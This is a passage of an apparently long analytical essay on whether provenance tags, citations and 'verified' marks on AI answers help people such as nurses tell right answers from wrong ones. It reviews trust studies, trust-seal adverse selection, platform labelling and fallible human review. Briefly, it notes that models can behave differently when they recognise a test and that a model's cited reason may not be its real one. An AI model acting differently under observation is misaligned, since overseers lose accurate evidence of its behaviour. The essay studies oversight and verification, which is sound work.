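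petermccannstrain gives an example of what this can catch. An agent refuses a refund and correctly cites a promotional code that rules refunds out. Anyone who reads the reasoning would approve it. But if someone replaces the code with a refundable one and the agent still refuses, the code wasn't the reason.

The result would apply only to the model and the kind of question tested, so the hospital would have to repeat the experiment for each new fingerprint. The questions would have to look like ordinary work, since models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers should also check separately whether answers with predictive tags are more often right, because a model can accurately report the rule it used even if that rule gives wrong answers.

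For simple calculations, the hospital can avoid the problem by using a method proposed by Lyu and colleagues, in which the model translates a question into a short program and ordinary software runs it. If MedModel 3 writes "15 × 20" and a calculator produces the 300, the number did come from the written formula. The experiment would still be needed for steps that no calculator can run, such as the model's decision that a remark about jaundice in the doctor's notes doesn't matter.

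## Whether people and institutions check tags and read them correctly

Even an accurate tag backed by a sound check is useless if a nurse never looks at it, and it can do harm if the nurse takes a valid signature to mean that the dose is right. Supporters expect tags to help people trust the answers that deserve it, while critics expect people to trust tagged answers more whether or not they are right.

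To tell these apart, researchers have to measure trust in right and wrong answers separately. Suppose nurses accept 80 of every 100 right doses and 60 of every 100 wrong ones. If tags change these figures to 90 and 40, the supporters are right. If tags change them to 90 and 70, the critics are right, because nurses trust the assistant more but are no better at telling right doses from wrong ones. When most answers are right, average trust rises in both cases, so measuring only average trust can't settle the dispute.

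### Citations and explanations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, and others got random links from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.13.

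Ding and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that even random citations raise trust. The 0.13 difference is between two estimates that each have a standard error of about 0.09, so it could be chance. They also didn't compare trust with whether the answers were right. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did make that comparison and found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, which favours the supporters.

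In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would give the right one the higher estimate about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, which seems to support the critics' fear.

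A small study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), closely resembles the experiment on reasoning tags proposed earlier, in which people predict how a model will answer a changed question. Its 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

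### When the tag has already found the error

The best results for tags come from experiments in which the tag was always right. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested citations that open a panel with the steps behind a figure. In their first experiment, 90 people rated ten correct statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 with no explanation, 2.55 with citations and 2.44 with program code. Of the 30 people who saw code, 17 were beginners or had never programmed, so many could barely read it. The code still raised belief about as much as the citations did, though the printed results beside it may have helped.

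In the second experiment, with 90 new participants, four of the ten statements were wrong and the citation panel marked the errors in red. People who saw the red marks rated the wrong statements as less accurate than people who saw code or nothing. This is evidence that readers heed a specific warning, but the software had already done the checking.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on that checking. In the study, 81 people rated short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts had no tag, some had a banner saying that AI wrote them, and some had a panel showing how many claims had been verified, such as "5/5".

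| What readers saw | Fabricated text | True text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The last difference is 1.82 standard deviations, a very large effect. Part of it may come from the topic, because every fabricated text with a panel was about matcha tea. More importantly, the researchers set the panels by hand to be correct. When they ran their actual scoring system on 200 AI answers, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 53.5% of the time. Nobody tested how readers respond to a panel that wrongly presents a fabricated text as reliable, but they would probably trust it too, given how closely they followed the correct panels.

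### How often people look

Most people don't check the citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants hovered over a citation, which revealed its address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Those who checked random citations trusted the answer about as much as people who had no citations, so checking removed the unearned trust. But it didn't noticeably lower their trust in the chatbot's later answers.

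Other studies found similar rates. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time and were still mostly satisfied with the answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked links, and a study of health questions in which about 7% did. The nurse's question is also about health, so a tag that needs a click would probably go unread most of the time.

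Even peer reviewers, whose job includes catching errors, don't reliably check citations. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) also trusted citations until something looked wrong. Both samples are small.

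### What an AI label does to everything else

An "AI" label alone doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is right, but it changes what people believe. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. Earlier experiments had mixed results, and some found no effect on credibility.

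Disclosing AI use can penalise people for being honest. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, even when they already suspected it. A hospital that discloses AI use in a carefully reviewed leaflet may lose readers to a website that discloses nothing.

Labels also affect how people judge the items around them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make people find the rest more credible, even after researchers explain how they assign the warnings. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human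 and AI profiles. Testing one labelled answer on its own can therefore miss much of the label's effect.

### What platforms do with the marks

The implied truth effect matters most when labels are patchy, as they are on social media. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin, such as Content Credentials or a watermark. The researchers uploaded them to four platforms on 21 September 2026 and, 24 hours later, counted the labels that the platforms had added automatically.

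| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

They then downloaded what they could and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own detectors read. Only TikTok consistently added a signal for its own label. If someone saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may therefore have little to detect.

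The researchers also collected 10,722 public posts, mostly on subjects such as war, floods and elections, and examined 500 by hand. Only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes had a label from the platform, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Judging by eye is uncertain, and the reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate to substantial. Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

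Because there are so few labels, a missing one means little, as with the unmarked leaflets. If 10% of realistic posts are deepfakes, the absence of a label lowers the chance that a post is a deepfake only to about 7%, but the implied truth effect may lead viewers to trust unlabelled posts much more than that drop justifies.

Coverage seems to be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier upload test in 2026 in which Instagram labelled 14% of AI files, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half, although its files came from fewer tools. The September test also took place before the EU's marking duty applied to older AI systems. The law is looser for platforms than for AI providers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists labelling as one way to do so, but doesn't mandate it.

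### When the seal attracts the wrong sites

Trust seals, the badges that certify a website's good privacy or business practices, are a similar case. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites with and without a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer. SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman, had used automated tests to rate the sites for spam, spyware and other hazards. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail such tests.

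The explanation is adverse selection. A seal makes visitors more willing to register or buy, and a dubious site needs that help more than a famous one, so it has more reason to apply. If inspection is weak, it can also get the seal as easily as any other site. TRUSTe relied heavily on what sites reported about themselves. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and none of 3,416 complaints since 2003 had led it to require a change from a member.

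By Bayes' rule, a seal should raise a reader's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing it. Edelman suggests that the scheme survived because many visitors were slow to learn this. The early members were reputable, and later members could benefit from that reputation. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by the later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006.

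TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe did some inspection, but not that the inspection was strict enough to reverse the selection. A better objection is that the seal mainly concerned privacy, while SiteAdvisor tested for other things. Edelman answers that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Those visitors make the same mistake as the nurse who reads a proof of origin as a sign that the dose is correct.

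A seal need not attract a disproportionate share of untrustworthy sites. BBBOnLine, a rival that investigated its applicants, had three untrustworthy sites among 287 (1.0%), compared with 2.5% among sites without its seal, though with only three cases the difference could be due to chance. This kind of selection also can't occur if everyone must carry the tag, because nobody chooses whether to apply, or if a false claim can't pass the check. For example, a provider that runs a cheaper model can't produce a valid proof for MedModel 3's fingerprint.

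A sound proof prevents adverse selection only for the claim it proves. A provider whose model is poor but has a genuine fingerprint can attach a valid proof of origin to every answer, and it has more to gain from looking rigorous than a competitor with a long record of correct doses. If poor models carry such proofs more often than good ones, a proof of origin will be evidence that a model is less reliable, even though every proof is true.

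### A reviewer who makes mistakes

A person will still need to check some tags. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* examines what can be guaranteed if that person sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose MedModel 3 draws up a ward's medicine schedule and asserts that the schedule meets ten requirements. A pharmacist repeatedly picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant records, and compares them with the originals.

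If the schedule breaks even one requirement, a random pick finds it with probability at least 1/10. If the pharmacist carries out a check correctly at least 90% of the time, each check exposes the bad schedule with probability at least 9%, so it passes with probability at most 91%. In general, the limit is

1 − *c*(1 − *q*),

where *c* is the lowest chance that the reviewer carries out the check correctly and *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correct check.

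The pharmacist keeps a score that starts at 1, divides it by 0.91 after each passed check, and ends the review after any failure. The pharmacist accepts the schedule when the score reaches 20, which takes 32 passes. For a bad schedule, the score can't grow on average, because the chance of failure cancels the gain from passing. A score that starts at 1, never falls below zero and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the risk of accepting a bad schedule is at most 5%, whatever the model writes in reply.

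A good schedule may fail, because each check gives the pharmacist another chance to see a fault that isn't there. If every mistake is of this kind, a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time has only a 3% chance of passing a good schedule on all 32 checks. For a pharmacist who is right 99% of the time, 29 checks are enough, and the chance of passing a good schedule on all of them is 75%.

Picking requirements at random is also inefficient when the list is this short. Going through all ten requirements twice takes 20 checks and leaves at most a 1% risk. With 100 requirements, the random method needs more than 300 passed checks, which is more than any pharmacist would do. Random checking works much better when a single check can expose an error anywhere in the answer, as Freivalds' shortcut does for a matrix product. In the paper's example, five such checks, each done correctly about 99% of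 the time, accept a false claim at most 3.3% of the time and a true claim at least 91% of the time.

The guarantee depends on conditions that are hard to meet on a ward:

- The list of requirements must be complete, and the original records must be right.
- The reviewer must keep some picks random. If the model's replies steer all the questions, it can steer them away from the fault.
- The figure for *c* must hold at every point in the review, including when the reviewer is tired or the model presents true records confusingly. An average from a training exercise isn't enough.
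- A corrected schedule needs a new review. If the model can revise and resubmit indefinitely, the 5% risk applies to each attempt.

Nobody has measured *c* for real reviewers, and the paper's tests used only language models. The citation studies suggest *c* could be very low for optional checks. If the pharmacist carried out only a tenth of the checks and approved the rest unchecked, the ten-requirement schedule would need 299 passes.

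### Who issues, revokes, pays and is liable

For AI outputs, the provider usually computes the model's fingerprint and holds the key that signs the answers. The provider also has the most to gain from a flattering tag. An outside evaluator can vouch for the fingerprint, but this helps only if the evaluator can afford to refuse to vouch for it. TRUSTe earned its income from the sites it certified, charging each up to $7,999 a year. As Edelman points out, such an issuer earns a fee only when it certifies a site.

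Charging less and inspecting more is difficult too. BBBOnLine's stricter privacy programme had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones. If hospitals or a public body paid for inspecting medical models, the inspector would not depend on the provider's fees, but they would still have to pay for enough pharmacists to do the work.

Revocation covers two cases. If someone steals the provider's signing key, the provider has to announce which key is no longer valid and from what time, and the hospital's software has to check for such announcements before it accepts a signature. If pharmacists discover that MedModel 3 mishandles liver disease, the key is still valid and the fingerprint still matches, so someone has to withdraw the approval attached to that fingerprint. The provider would lose customers by doing so, which is a good reason to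 give this power to the evaluator or a regulator.

Liability gives an issuer a reason to care about mistakes, but issuers of trust seals avoided it. TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposed making issuers pay when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care and having regulators publish complaints about certified sites. Similar liability claims against auditors and credit-rating agencies have had mixed success.

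Liability for an AI answer could be divided according to the statements in its tag. The provider would be liable for a false model name, the evaluator for a careless test score, and the hospital for ignoring a failed check. This doesn't settle who is liable when every statement is true but the recommended dose is wrong. The EU's fines for missing marks don't settle it either, because a correctly marked answer can still recommend the wrong dose.

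### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is for software to check the tags and interrupt people only when a check fails. The nurse's software could automatically verify the signature, compare the fingerprint with the evaluator's list, look up the formulary entry and redo the multiplication. Law and colleagues' tests of red marks suggest that readers would heed a warning about a specific failure. When evidence needs human judgement, *Show me the evidence* suggests that people are more likely to use it if it appears beside the claim rather than behind a link.

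Software should issue a "verified" mark only for things it can check exactly, such as a signature or a sum. A language model judging whether an answer is right can make mistakes. In simulations for *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% to 9% of deliberately wrong answers to one set of science questions. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of another model's wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to measure that before showing a "verified" mark based on a model's judgment.

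Tags could also state what nobody checked, for example "Dose rule and arithmetic checked; liver disease not checked." The evidence for this is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that people lowered their confidence when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers didn't become more accurate. General warnings do worse. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which a warning that AI makes mistakes reduced trust in the system but not reliance on particular misleading articles. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes an experiment on labels themselves, in which half of the participants learn that a platform's AI detector makes mistakes before they judge four posts.

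Penalties work only if someone catches the false tags. If a provider gains $100,000 from false tags and has a 5% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $2 million to make cheating unprofitable. Cheap random audits can raise the chance of being caught, which allows a smaller fine. Nobody has compared AI providers that face penalties with those that don't, so the argument for penalties currently rests on incentives like these and on the history of trust seals.

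### A trial on the wards

A field trial could settle much of the dispute. Hospitals would randomly assign wards to one of three versions of the assistant. The first would show answers without tags, the second would show answers with tags that nurses can open, and the third would show answers that software has checked, with failures and unchecked points displayed on screen. Everyone on a ward should get the same version, because a tag on one answer can change how people read the untagged answer next to it. Nurses would record whether they accept each dose, and a pharmacist who can't see the tags would review every dose before a child receives it.

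The trial would mainly measure the shares of right and wrong doses that nurses accept in each group. It needs about 95 wrong doses per group to detect a fall in their acceptance from 60% to 40%. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, each group needs about 4,750 answers, and more in practice because nurses on the same ward behave alike. The trial should run for several months, since people may open tags in the first week and ignore them by the tenth.

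The checking software must make its usual mistakes during the trial, or the result will make the tags look better than they are, as in an experiment with hand-set panels. Nurses could also work through simulated cases in which a wrong dose is marked "verified", since arranging this with real patients would be too dangerous. If tags make nurses accept more wrong doses, the hospital should hide the tags and have the software check them in the background.
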